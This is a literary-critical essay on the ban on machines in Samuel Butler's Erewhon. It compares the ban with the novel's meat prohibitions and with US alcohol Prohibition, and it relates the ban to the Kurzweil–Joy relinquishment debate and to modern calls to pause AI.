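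The leniency was partly sensible. If nobody has broken a law for generations, one ignorant foreigner is unlikely to lead others to break it, and the country gains little by making an example of him. But his fair hair also seems to have helped him, and a dark-haired traveller with the same watch might have stayed in prison.

The narrator's luck lasts less than a year. At court the King asks him whether his country tolerates inventions as dangerous as watches. He answers that watches are dying out, keeps quiet about railways and telegraphs, and describes a balloon ascent, which the King takes for a lie. Later he moves out of the merchant's house because of his hopeless love for Arowhena, and unhappiness begins to spoil his looks. The poor complain about his pension. A newspaper article, which he believes the merchant inspired, argues that his hair does him little credit because he has reportedly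 said hair like his is common at home. Then he hears that the King has begun to dwell on the watch.

In chapter XXVIII a cashier warns the narrator that the authorities are about to prosecute him for measles. Their real grievances are that he owned a watch and supposedly tried to bring machinery back. Typhus would be the proper charge, but they fear that a jury would find extenuating circumstances and acquit him. He has neither disease. Measles is a lesser offence, which Erewhonians overlook in the young much as the English overlook youthful misbehaviour, but a man of the narrator's age can still get a sufficient sentence for it.

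Butler may not have worked this out very carefully. The judge in the consumption case says he would have imposed nearly the same sentence if the jury had acquitted the prisoner, for the crime of "having been maligned unjustly". If other judges agreed, the prosecutors had little to fear from an acquittal.

The magistrate took the narrator's watch on his first day in the country, and nothing about it had changed since. The narrator had not tried to reintroduce any machinery, and had told the King that England had few machines he would disapprove of. But he had lost his looks, his host's goodwill and the King's trust. The cashier says the prosecution will go ahead unless the King changes his mind. A severe law that nobody breaks still lets a ruler forgive a visitor in the autumn and prosecute him for the same act the following summer.

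### The Queen's balloon

The Queen's workmen build the narrator a flying machine while the King is preparing to prosecute him for owning a watch. The machine is a balloon, which is supposed to take the narrator to the god of the air so that he can end a drought. He assures the Queen that it needs no complicated machinery, only oiled silk, ropes, a car and some light gas. She is so eager to see a man rise into the sky that she suppresses any scruples. Before asking the King's permission, she has her maids buy and oil the silk and orders the antiquaries to show her workmen how to make the gas.

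The King first laughs at the idea of a balloon flight and considers forbidding it. He relents partly because he always gives in to the Queen, and partly because he expects the balloon to collapse after a few feet and break the narrator's neck. The narrator will face impeachment over the flight if the drought continues, but nobody suggests impeaching him for building a balloon.

The narrator's balloon was almost certainly illegal. The law forbids all new inventions, however simple, and the King's disbelief suggests that Erewhonians had no memory of balloons. The narrator knew nothing about balloons. He drew a pattern, but he doubts that he could have attached the car without a foreman who often foresaw problems that the narrator had missed and suggested solutions. The foreman was therefore inventing, which the law treats as having typhus, a crime in Erewhon. The narrator bribed him, but thinks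 the foreman would have helped without a bribe.

An able Erewhonian craftsman could still invent after four or five centuries of prohibition, and enjoyed it. The balloon took a few weeks at most to build, and about thirty men held the ropes on the morning of the flight. The crowd wished the narrator well, although they knew he had displeased the court. The ban gave way as soon as someone powerful wanted a new machine, though she wanted it only out of curiosity.

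### Professors who object to progress

The Colleges of Unreason discourage all new ideas, not just new machines. At a supper in his honour, the narrator says that people ought to encourage original thought, and he has to take it back at once. His hosts believe that a man's business is to think as his neighbours do. The Professor of Worldly Wisdom, who is nearly eighty, is said to have suppressed more originality than perhaps anyone alive. He is president of a society for suppressing useless knowledge and obliterating the past more completely. The examiners have refused one man a degree for being right too often and too seriously.

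The Colleges publish no class lists and discourage students from competing. When the narrator objects that no art or science can advance unless people try to outdo one another, a professor agrees and adds, "therefore we object to progress". His reply fits the treatise, which argues that machines improve because their owners compete. But this attitude has not spread far beyond the Colleges, since the merchant made his fortune on the stock exchange.

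A younger professor offers a milder rule. He likes progress, but thinks a man who knows more than his neighbours should keep his knowledge to himself until he knows whether they are likely to agree with him. An inventor could in theory follow this rule, but he would have to describe an illegal machine to his neighbours to find out whether they were likely to agree.

This teaching may have made little difference. The narrator noticed that most students paid little attention to it, and that those with special tastes learned what they liked anyway. The Colleges probably had more influence on the clergymen, bank managers and straighteners they trained than on craftsmen like the Queen's foreman.

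Judging by the narrator's account, offences were probably rare because people no longer wanted machines rather than because they feared the law. He hears of no inspectors searching workshops and no recent trials of inventors. By his time most people had never thought of building an engine and had no living relative who had ridden on a train.

Most people also seem not to have been very horrified by machines. The magistrate hated the watch and the King called such things dangerous, but the Queen's workmen and the crowd had no objection to a balloon. When the jury convicted the consumptive, spectators tried to applaud. The prosecutors evidently did not expect the same feeling against a healthy man who had owned a watch. The law could punish owning a watch as severely as having typhus, but it was harder to make people feel the same disgust. This evidence is weak, because the extenuating circumstances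 may have been only the narrator's hair and his ignorance of the law.

Custom therefore stopped most people in Erewhon from inventing machines, and the law dealt with the few it did not stop. The foreman was probably one of them. He had apparently never invented anything illegal until the Queen told him to.

### The ban on meat

The Erewhonians had tried to ban meat before they banned machinery, with much worse results. Chapters XXVI and XXVII describe an old prophet who persuaded them that if it was wrong to kill and eat people, it was also wrong to kill and eat animals. He let them eat animals that had died naturally, had been born prematurely or deformed, or had committed suicide. The educated accepted his teaching first, and the poor then followed, or said they did.

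After his death his disciples made the rules stricter. They forbade milk, because it belonged to the calf, and fresh eggs, because each might have become a chicken. An inspector had to certify that any eggs on sale were too old to hatch. The labels read "Laid not less than three months", and people used such eggs in puddings or to make themselves vomit.

People soon learned to use the exceptions. Animals began to die natural deaths in suspicious circumstances. Suicide, previously confined to donkeys, spread to sheep and cattle, some of which could scent a butcher's knife a mile away and would run straight onto it. Dogs that had never touched poultry or lambs started killing them, and the law counted these as natural deaths because killing is in a dog's nature. Their owners took to breeding the animals that would tempt a dog. Then a judge ruled that an animal killed in self-defence had also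 died a natural death, and harmless animals began to attack their owners with great ferocity. Butchers displayed lambs with an inspector's certificate stating that they had been killed in self-defence.

Magistrates could not believe every claim that a cow had killed itself, and their occasional convictions frightened people. But they could do almost nothing when a dog killed the animal, because the tooth marks were plain and nobody could prove that the owner had intended the killing. Truly legal meat hardly existed, because other animals usually reached a carcass first, and what they left was often poisonous.

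The law was close to repeal when a pestilence broke out. Priests and prophets blamed it on people eating forbidden meat, and about two hundred years after the old prophet's death the country banned meat in every form. Shops could sell only grain, fruit and vegetables. This removed the exceptions, but people still ate meat in secret, buying it at night from illegal dens. Whenever the law was again near repeal, a disaster or a fanatic revived it, and the authorities imprisoned people by the thousand.

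One student, whose doctor told him to eat meat for his health, bought a steak from one of these dens and felt much better the next morning. He kept going back, and grew healthier but more ashamed. He tried to live like the better students, who he was sure never touched meat, but most of them ate it now and then and took him as their model. An official who was always looking for lawbreakers finally caught him with half a shoulder of mutton, and the student hanged himself.

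Six or seven hundred years after the prophet's death, a professor of botany brought about the end of the ban on meat by extending it to plants. He argued that plants and animals have a common ancestry and that plants are intelligent in their own affairs, so killing a cabbage is as wrong as killing a sheep. People could eat only fruit that was about to rot and cabbage leaves that had turned yellow, and they had to plant the pips. Many Erewhonians believed that he secretly ate a lot of meat and wanted to make the law ridiculous. At his suggestion they consulted an oracle, which replied that people must eat or be eaten. A considerable majority then voted to repeal the laws against meat. The strict vegetarians tried to live on a jam made of apples and yellow cabbage leaves, but they gave up and ate roast beef.

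On these dates, the total ban on meat remained law for four or five hundred years, as long as the ban on machines had lasted when the narrator arrived. The meat ban failed because people disobeyed it throughout.

### Alcohol in the United States

Americans lived under a similar law from 1920 to 1933, when the Constitution forbade anyone to make, transport or sell alcoholic drinks. *From Prohibition to Regulation* describes how they broke it openly and on a huge scale. Rum runners smuggled in liquor and speakeasies sold it. Some of what people drank was poisonous, and many people went to jail.

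Illegal sellers did not report their sales, so economists have to estimate drinking under Prohibition from its effects. Miron and Zwiebel did this in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), using statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption at first fell to about 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then rose within several years to 60 or 70 per cent. It hardly changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its original level.

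A fall of 30 or 40 per cent is large, though these figures are sometimes used to show that Prohibition failed. It is harder to tell how much of the fall the law caused. If the law had still been reducing drinking in 1933, drinking should have jumped when the law ended. Drinking had also been declining since 1910, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that regards Prohibition as a failure. It cites an estimate by the economist Clark Warburton that Americans bought perhaps 20 per cent less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14.

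Later studies tried to isolate the law's own effect and found that it was smaller. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the effect was modest and that the law may even have increased drinking. He suggested that people may not have cared much about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or, with some support from his findings, that illegal sellers may have kept prices down by avoiding taxes and regulations. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, to estimate that the constitutional ban reduced the disease by 10 to 20 per cent, while earlier bans by individual states had very little effect.

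A ban on alcohol can fail to stop drinking and still prevent some deaths, because people who drink less do less damage to their livers. A partly effective ban on invention would not have been enough. "The Book of the Machines" warns about what machines would become after long improvement, and a few secret workshops might have been enough to keep improving them.

### Why the ban on machines held

| | Meat in Erewhon | Alcohol in the United States | Machines in Erewhon |
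|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Strong throughout | Strong throughout | Strong enough for a civil war, later almost none |
| Hiding the offence | Easy | Easy, though many did not bother | Easy with a watch, impossible with a railway |
| Exceptions | Several at first, later none | Drinking itself stayed legal | Machines older than 271 years |
| Opponents | Numerous, and able to win a vote | Numerous, and able to win a vote | Wiped out after the war |
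| Foreign supply | Not needed | Smugglers | None that the narrator hears of |

People broke both laws against eating meat because they wanted it. After the second law closed every loophole in the first, they bought meat illegally from dens, so the loopholes mattered less than they seem to.

Demand for machines must once have been strong, since the machinists fought for years to get them back, but the ban held because that demand could die out. By contrast, every generation could discover meat for itself. The student needed only a dark night, some money and a pan to try it, and he felt the benefit by morning. A railway journey would have required a coal mine, a foundry and skills that the country had lost, so people born after the war never found out what they were missing.

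A watch is more like meat, because one person can own and enjoy it in private. If the ban was weak anywhere, it was probably for small devices. Officials found the narrator's watch only because they emptied his innermost pocket. An Erewhonian who had hidden a forbidden clock would be unlikely to have shown it to a foreigner whom the court was watching. The students who ate meat all believed that the others abstained, so the graduates who told the narrator that nobody broke the law on machines could have been equally mistaken.

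The meat-eaters also survived as a political force. Worldly people sneered at the law throughout its history, and when the botanist gave them an opportunity, they had the votes to repeal it. The victors of the civil war had left no machinists to repeal the ban on invention. Mountains also kept out foreign machines, whereas the Americans had to guard long borders and coasts against smugglers.

The odd limit of 271 years may also have helped the ban on machines last. The prophet's principle had no obvious stopping point, and the botanist destroyed the law by extending it to vegetables. Someone could have tried the same argument with machines by demanding the abolition of spades as well as engines, but the treatise's limit was already a compromise, so an Erewhonian could answer that the law covered only recent inventions and that his spade was old.

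### Kurzweil's objection

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has argued that no society could enforce a broad ban on a technology without making matters worse. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) was a reply to Bill Joy, who had proposed relinquishment that April. Kurzweil shared Joy's fear of machines and organisms that copy themselves. But he thought that if responsible people abandoned a whole field, such as nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms), the work would continue underground, and only terrorists and other reckless people would have the dangerous knowledge. He made much the same argument to the House Science Committee of the US Congress in 2003.

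Kurzweil went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He held that only a "worldwide totalitarian system" could stop technical progress, and that even this would probably fail to remove the danger. Secret work would favour destructive uses, and the people who might have developed defences would lack the tools. He also considered broad relinquishment economic suicide for any company or country with competitors. He accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as an agreement among nanotechnologists not to build anything that can copy itself in the natural environment.

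The history of Erewhon supports his view of how such a ban begins, since the Erewhonians secured theirs only after fighting a civil war and crushing the losing side. It gives less support to his view of how a ban continues, because by the narrator's time the government seems to have made almost no effort to enforce the ban on machines. The meat laws, which failed, required spies in the streets and thousands of prisoners. When a ban requires that much policing, people probably still want the banned thing very much, and the policing may show that the ban is failing more than it helps the ban succeed.

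But Erewhon had advantages that Joy's proposal would lack. It was an isolated country with no competitors, so it could become poor by giving up machines, but it could not lose markets or wars to a rival. It also banned almost everything at once and did not try to remove dangerous technologies while keeping useful ones such as medicine. Kurzweil thinks that such a separation is impossible because modern technologies depend so closely on one another.

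The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle made a stronger version of the objection in an interview quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM*. He said that relinquishment has to be completely effective or it is not effective at all, since a ban that 99.99 per cent of people obey leaves the technology in the hands of the rest. This is less true of the machines in the treatise than it may be of a germ that one careless person could release. If only one inventor in ten thousand kept working, alone and in secret, machines would improve much more slowly, and the treatise's author feared how fast they were improving.

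Joy never seems to have answered Kurzweil point by point, but he dealt with parts of the objection in interviews. In 2000 he told Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that it was no use relying on defences, because they fail if a single new virus gets through. He worried less about villains than about ordinary businesses whose products turn out disastrously. He admitted that these are hard to police, and the institutions to do it did not yet exist.

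Three years later, Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, asked Joy whether he was calling for the kind of government intrusion he disliked in the war on terrorism. Joy said he was not, because centralised schemes do not work. He thought scientists should police themselves, perhaps under an oath like the one doctors take. He also argued that people who refuse to give up any dangerous technology may end up in a police state that claims to protect them from its misuse, so they may have to give up some of the technology's power to keep their civil liberties.

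This is a fair reply to the charge of totalitarianism, particularly as Kurzweil's own alternative includes computer-assisted police surveillance. It is weaker against the charge that work would go underground, since the people most likely to work in secret are the least likely to keep an oath. Joy didn't expect scientists to accept such limits willingly either, and told Reiss that it would take a "catastrophe" to persuade them.

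The two men agreed more in practice than their argument suggests. The Foresight Institute reported that in October 2005 they wrote a joint newspaper article objecting to the publication of the genome of the 1918 flu virus. They called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a large programme to develop defences against new viruses. Such limits would restrict far less than the Erewhonian ban, but they would be harder to enforce than a ban on railways because anyone can copy a genome in private.

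## Whether the novel mocks or recommends the ban

Butler almost certainly did not want his readers to smash their machines, but it is harder to say whether he thought the professor's fear was foolish. The narrator sneers at the ban but never answers the argument for it, and Butler's own remarks are mostly about other things.

### The narrator's contempt

The narrator first gives his opinion in chapter IX, when he says the professor won the country over by his "reasoning, or unreasoning". "Unreasoning" is an insult in English but nearly a compliment in Erewhon, where the university trains people in unreason, and the narrator probably intended the pun. His other remarks in the machine chapters are fairly mild. He notes that the victors lost incalculable amounts of blood and money to root out the mischief, "so they thought". In a footnote to chapter XXV he plans to collect stories of engines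 that know their drivers and play tricks on strangers, but adds that he does not believe the professor's theory.

The narrator is much ruder about the Erewhonians in the chapters on meat and vegetables, which Butler seems to have added in 1901. He opens chapter XXVI by complaining that they are "easily led by the nose" and will sacrifice common sense to logic whenever a learned man impresses them. In the next sentence he remarks that they cut their throats over machinery, which he treats as a less striking example of the same weakness. At the end of chapter XXVII he sees no hope for them until they learn that "reason uncorrected by instinct is as bad as instinct uncorrected by reason".

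The narrator therefore finds the ban odd and harmful in the 1872 edition but despises it in the 1901 edition. The difference may be a little smaller than this suggests, because Butler went over the whole book in 1901 and could have changed the earlier remarks too.

The narrator's moral about reason and instinct suits the ban on meat better than the ban on machines. The botanist took his principle so far that, by the narrator's reckoning, following it would have starved everyone within a year. The professor saw that abolishing every machine would kill people even faster, and he did not propose it. He also relied on instinct at the most important point. When his opponents calculated that people would be better fed as the machines' domestic animals, he answered that the idea horrified him. The charge of reasoning without instinct fits these opponents better than it fits him.

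The narrator could reply that the sounder instinct was to keep the railways. He writes in chapter XXVI that common sense develops "unexpected powers of resistance" when threatened. Its defenders won a vote in the dispute over meat, but if the machinists were also defending common sense, they did so in a civil war that they lost.

The narrator's opinion should not count for much, because he admits in chapter IX that he cannot bear having much to do with people who think differently from him, and he never says where the professor's argument goes wrong.

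### Reasons to take the fear seriously

The three machine chapters fill 31 pages of the Shrewsbury Edition of Butler, and the reply that machines are limbs takes up at most four. Some of the rest is plainly comic. The professor praises the "low cunning" of a potato, and expects that people will one day be able to tell from a single hair, under a microscope, whether it is safe to insult its owner. But his points about competition, population and steam power are serious, and a writer who only wanted to make the ban look silly could have left them out.

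Butler also kept returning to the idea, which is some evidence that he believed it. He rewrote and enlarged his letter of 1863 as "The Mechanical Creation", which a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed on 1 July 1865, and then rewrote and enlarged it again for the novel. But he also argued the other side, which weakens that evidence. Four weeks after the *Reasoner* article, the newspaper in Christchurch printed his opposing case under the title "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "a drunken meditation".

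In 1901 Butler said he was still fairly well satisfied with the parts of *Erewhon* that he had rewritten repeatedly, which include the treatise, but he was talking about how well he had written them. He went on to build on the view in "Lucubratio Ebria", which he says eventually led him to the theory of *Life and Habit* (1877), that living things grow and act as they do because they unconsciously remember what their ancestors did. He still believed this theory to be "quite sound" in 1901, but he makes no such claim for anything in the treatise.

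The pleasantness of Erewhon does not show that Butler recommends the ban. The people are handsome and good-natured, and the narrator thinks the university city may be the fairest in the world. But they also have a law that sends consumptives to hard labour, and few readers would conclude that Butler recommends it. Erewhonians may be agreeable in spite of their laws, just as many students at the Colleges of Unreason seem unharmed by their education.

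Readers cannot tell from the plot whether the professor was right about the danger. The Erewhonians destroyed their engines before the engines could develop further, so the story shows what they lost through the ban but not what it may have prevented. England kept its machines and was not ruled by them in 1870, but this is weak evidence against the professor, who was thinking in tens of thousands of years.

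### Did the professor mean it?

Erewhonian scholars often do not mean what they write. In chapter XXII the narrator finds articles in the best journals that plainly imply the opposite of what they state, and he learns that polite people look for a hidden "yea" in every "nay". The professor taught hypothetics, so his job was to invent impossible situations and answer questions about them. He could have written about conscious steam engines as an exercise, in which case the country tore up its railways because it took a joke literally.

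There isn't much to support this reading, though it would suit Butler's sense of humour. The narrator is describing the manners of his own day, centuries after the treatise appeared. He suspects the botanist of arguing in bad faith but never says the same of the professor. The professor also ends with a practical compromise, which he would hardly have needed if he expected no one to act.

### What Butler said in his prefaces

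Some reviewers in 1872 thought the machine chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler replied that few things would be more distasteful to him than laughing at Darwin. He had felt sure that readers would miss his intention, but had not wanted to weaken the chapters by explaining it. He hinted that the chapters were an example of the "specious misuse of analogy" aimed at a certain book, which he refused to name. The obvious candidate is *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing its teachings with the course of nature.

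The treatise is full of such analogies. The professor points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that people must likewise be part of the machines' reproductive system, since machines cannot reproduce without them. The comparison shows that reproduction need not happen inside a single body. But an engineer decides what kind of engine to build, while a bee does not choose what kind of clover grows, and the professor's argument depends on machines developing in ways that people do not control.

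He also imagines an early plant thinking about the first animals. It would have thought itself very clever if it had guessed that animals would one day become real vegetables. He says people make the same mistake when they assume that a life unlike their own cannot be higher, or cannot be life at all. This is a good warning against defining life too narrowly, but it is not evidence that a steam engine is alive.

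If the hint in the preface is sincere, Butler knew that the professor's argument was faulty. He could still have thought that the conclusion had some merit, since people often argue badly for things that are true. The same preface gives another sign that Butler disagreed with the professor. Some critics had accused Butler of denying that people are responsible for their actions, and he answered that anyone who denies this is "an enemy who deserves no quarter". The professor comes close to denying it when he claims that an engine driver cannot act otherwise than he does, although he himself thought determinism was good for morality.

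This preface is partly a joke. Butler writes as if he had visited Erewhon himself and explains away an error in his Latin. He also remarks that the art of "writing things that shall sound right and yet be wrong" has made many reputations, a phrase that could also describe the treatise. In 1901 he gave readers a reason not to rely too heavily on the preface, saying that he was not particularly proud of it and that an inexperienced writer whose head has been turned by success "is not to be trusted with a preface".

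Butler added in his new preface that there was "no central idea" underlying *Erewhon*. Before 1870 he had written only four detached pieces of it: the machine articles, the account of the unborn, the substance of the chapter on the Musical Banks and the consumptive's trial. This is a good reason not to treat the whole novel as leading up to a verdict on technology. Even if Butler was laughing at the laws on illness, for example, he was not necessarily laughing in the same way at the law on machines.

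The prefaces therefore make it unlikely that Butler accepted the treatise as it stands, and if he was telling the truth, they rule out Darwin as its target. But neither preface mentions the ban or says whether a country should ever give up a technology. Readers can only infer his opinion on that from his preference for the view that machines are limbs, which suggests he would not have wanted to give them up.

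### How critics have read the abolition

Atmore calls the novel an exercise in irony and thinks it is "moot" how seriously Butler expected readers to take it. He thinks the main problem with the treatise is blindness to what analogies imply, and Butler himself hints at something similar. He reads the treatise's potato example as deliberately absurd. If acting with a purpose were enough to prove consciousness, a potato that sends its shoots towards a cellar window would be conscious. He also points out that the professor contradicts himself by crediting machines with wills of their own when they "jib" or turn "churlish", then arguing that nothing has free will. Atmore suggests that if machines share the human tendency to fail, people have more reason to be irritated with them than to fear them.

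Atmore ends his essay by explaining the abolition itself. He starts from the limbs writer's claim that machines have freed the rich man's soul from matter, and from the narrator's plan to ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations. He argues that people can do such things with a clear conscience when they believe they are saving souls. Because the Erewhonians have largely done without God, they were able to smash their machines, and doing so freed them from worrying about anybody's soul.

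On this reading the ban looks almost healthy. The colonial part is persuasive, since the narrator's scheme depends on a steamer and guns as well as on religion. The religious part fits the text less well. The narrator at first says that the Erewhonians have little or no religious feeling, but he later finds priests, temples of the air god and a good deal of concern about souls, including a belief that the unborn pester couples until they are born.

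Gillott also takes the abolition seriously, but as a way to protect the human stock rather than to stop machines from taking over. His evidence includes the condemned mangle and a small change between the first two editions, where the fear of a "degeneracy of the human body", expressed by the writer who regards machines as limbs, became a fear for the "human race". He also quotes Butler's notebooks, which describe the "good swell", a man with breeding, health, looks, temper and fortune, as the creature towards which all nature has been working.

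This evidence suggests that Butler cared about heredity but does little to show that he supported the ban. The swell closely resembles the millionaire described by the writer who treats machines as extra limbs. That millionaire is more highly organised than other people because he can afford more machines. If Butler really admired such men, he had a reason not to want their carriages and special trains banned.

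Other critics use the novel to question the division between people and machines. Critical Posthumanism, a website on posthumanist thought, interprets the machine chapters as expressing doubt that people are masters of their technology. Kuskey, in *The Body Machinic*, a doctoral dissertation on Victorian culture, argues that today's hopes and fears about mechanical people and lifelike machines come from the Victorian habit of treating people and machines as opposites. Neither Erewhonian writer separates the two strictly. The professor cannot find a line between an eggshell and an egg-cup, and his critic counts a spade as part of the arm that holds it. Yet the ban makes sense only if people can distinguish themselves from their machines well enough to choose one over the other.

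### The ban in arguments about AI

Many people know Butler's name from the Butlerian Jihad, the crusade in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) in which humanity destroyed its computers and thinking machines long before the story begins. According to Blank's *The 19th Century Satire That Anticipated The Threat Of AI*, the name alludes to Samuel Butler. Herbert's commandment forbids machines for what they do, namely any made in the likeness of a human mind, while the Erewhonians banned machines by their date of invention, including watches and a mangle. Someone who wants to prohibit only advanced AI, and calls the idea Butlerian, has in mind a rule much closer to Herbert's.

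Blank, a former editor of the magazine that published his essay, thinks Butler meant the ban to mock people who were scandalised by evolution. In his reading, people who deny that species can change also deny that they can improve, and a society that took the same attitude to machines would lose the comfort that better machines bring. But Blank thinks the mockery fails, because Butler had "accidentally chanced upon a genuine moral problem". He argues that growing up means taking responsibility for important decisions and being free to make bad ones. If machines made those decisions, even for people's benefit, people would never grow up.

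The first half of this is compatible with the 1872 preface, where Butler denied laughing at Darwin but did not deny laughing at Darwin's opponents. It also explains the professor's outburst about his ancestors very well. But it fits the rest of the treatise badly, because the professor never denies that things change. He wants to destroy machines because he is convinced they are changing faster than anything ever has.

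The moral problem Blank raises is largely his own, and it improves on the professor's objection. The professor objected to being surpassed, which is a matter of rank, whereas Blank objects to people losing the chance to run their own lives, which would be a loss even to someone with no pride in the species. But Blank is defending the worry and says little about the ban. He leaves out the war that followed it and the writer who answered the treatise, so a reader could easily take the abolition for a sensible precaution.

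TechSpot reported that in January 2025 Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared the 1863 newspaper letter with the comment that the question of pausing or stopping AI was "over 161 years old". The letter is that old, and it does raise the question of whether people should act before machines overtake them. But it proposes immediately destroying every machine of every sort, which goes far beyond a pause. The professor's demand in the novel for an immediate stop to mechanical progress is a closer precedent, although he also wanted to destroy existing machines and meant the stop to be permanent.

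Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* treats the letter as Butler's settled opinion, summing up his answer to the machines as "Destroy them. All of them" and calling his conclusion Luddite. This fairly summarizes the letter's last demand, but Butler signed the letter "Cellarius" and predicted earlier in it that people would probably be better off under the machines. Two years later he published the opposite case in the same newspaper. In the novel, even the professor, the fiercest enemy of machines, agreed to spare those more than three hundred years old, though he would have preferred a limit of five hundred.
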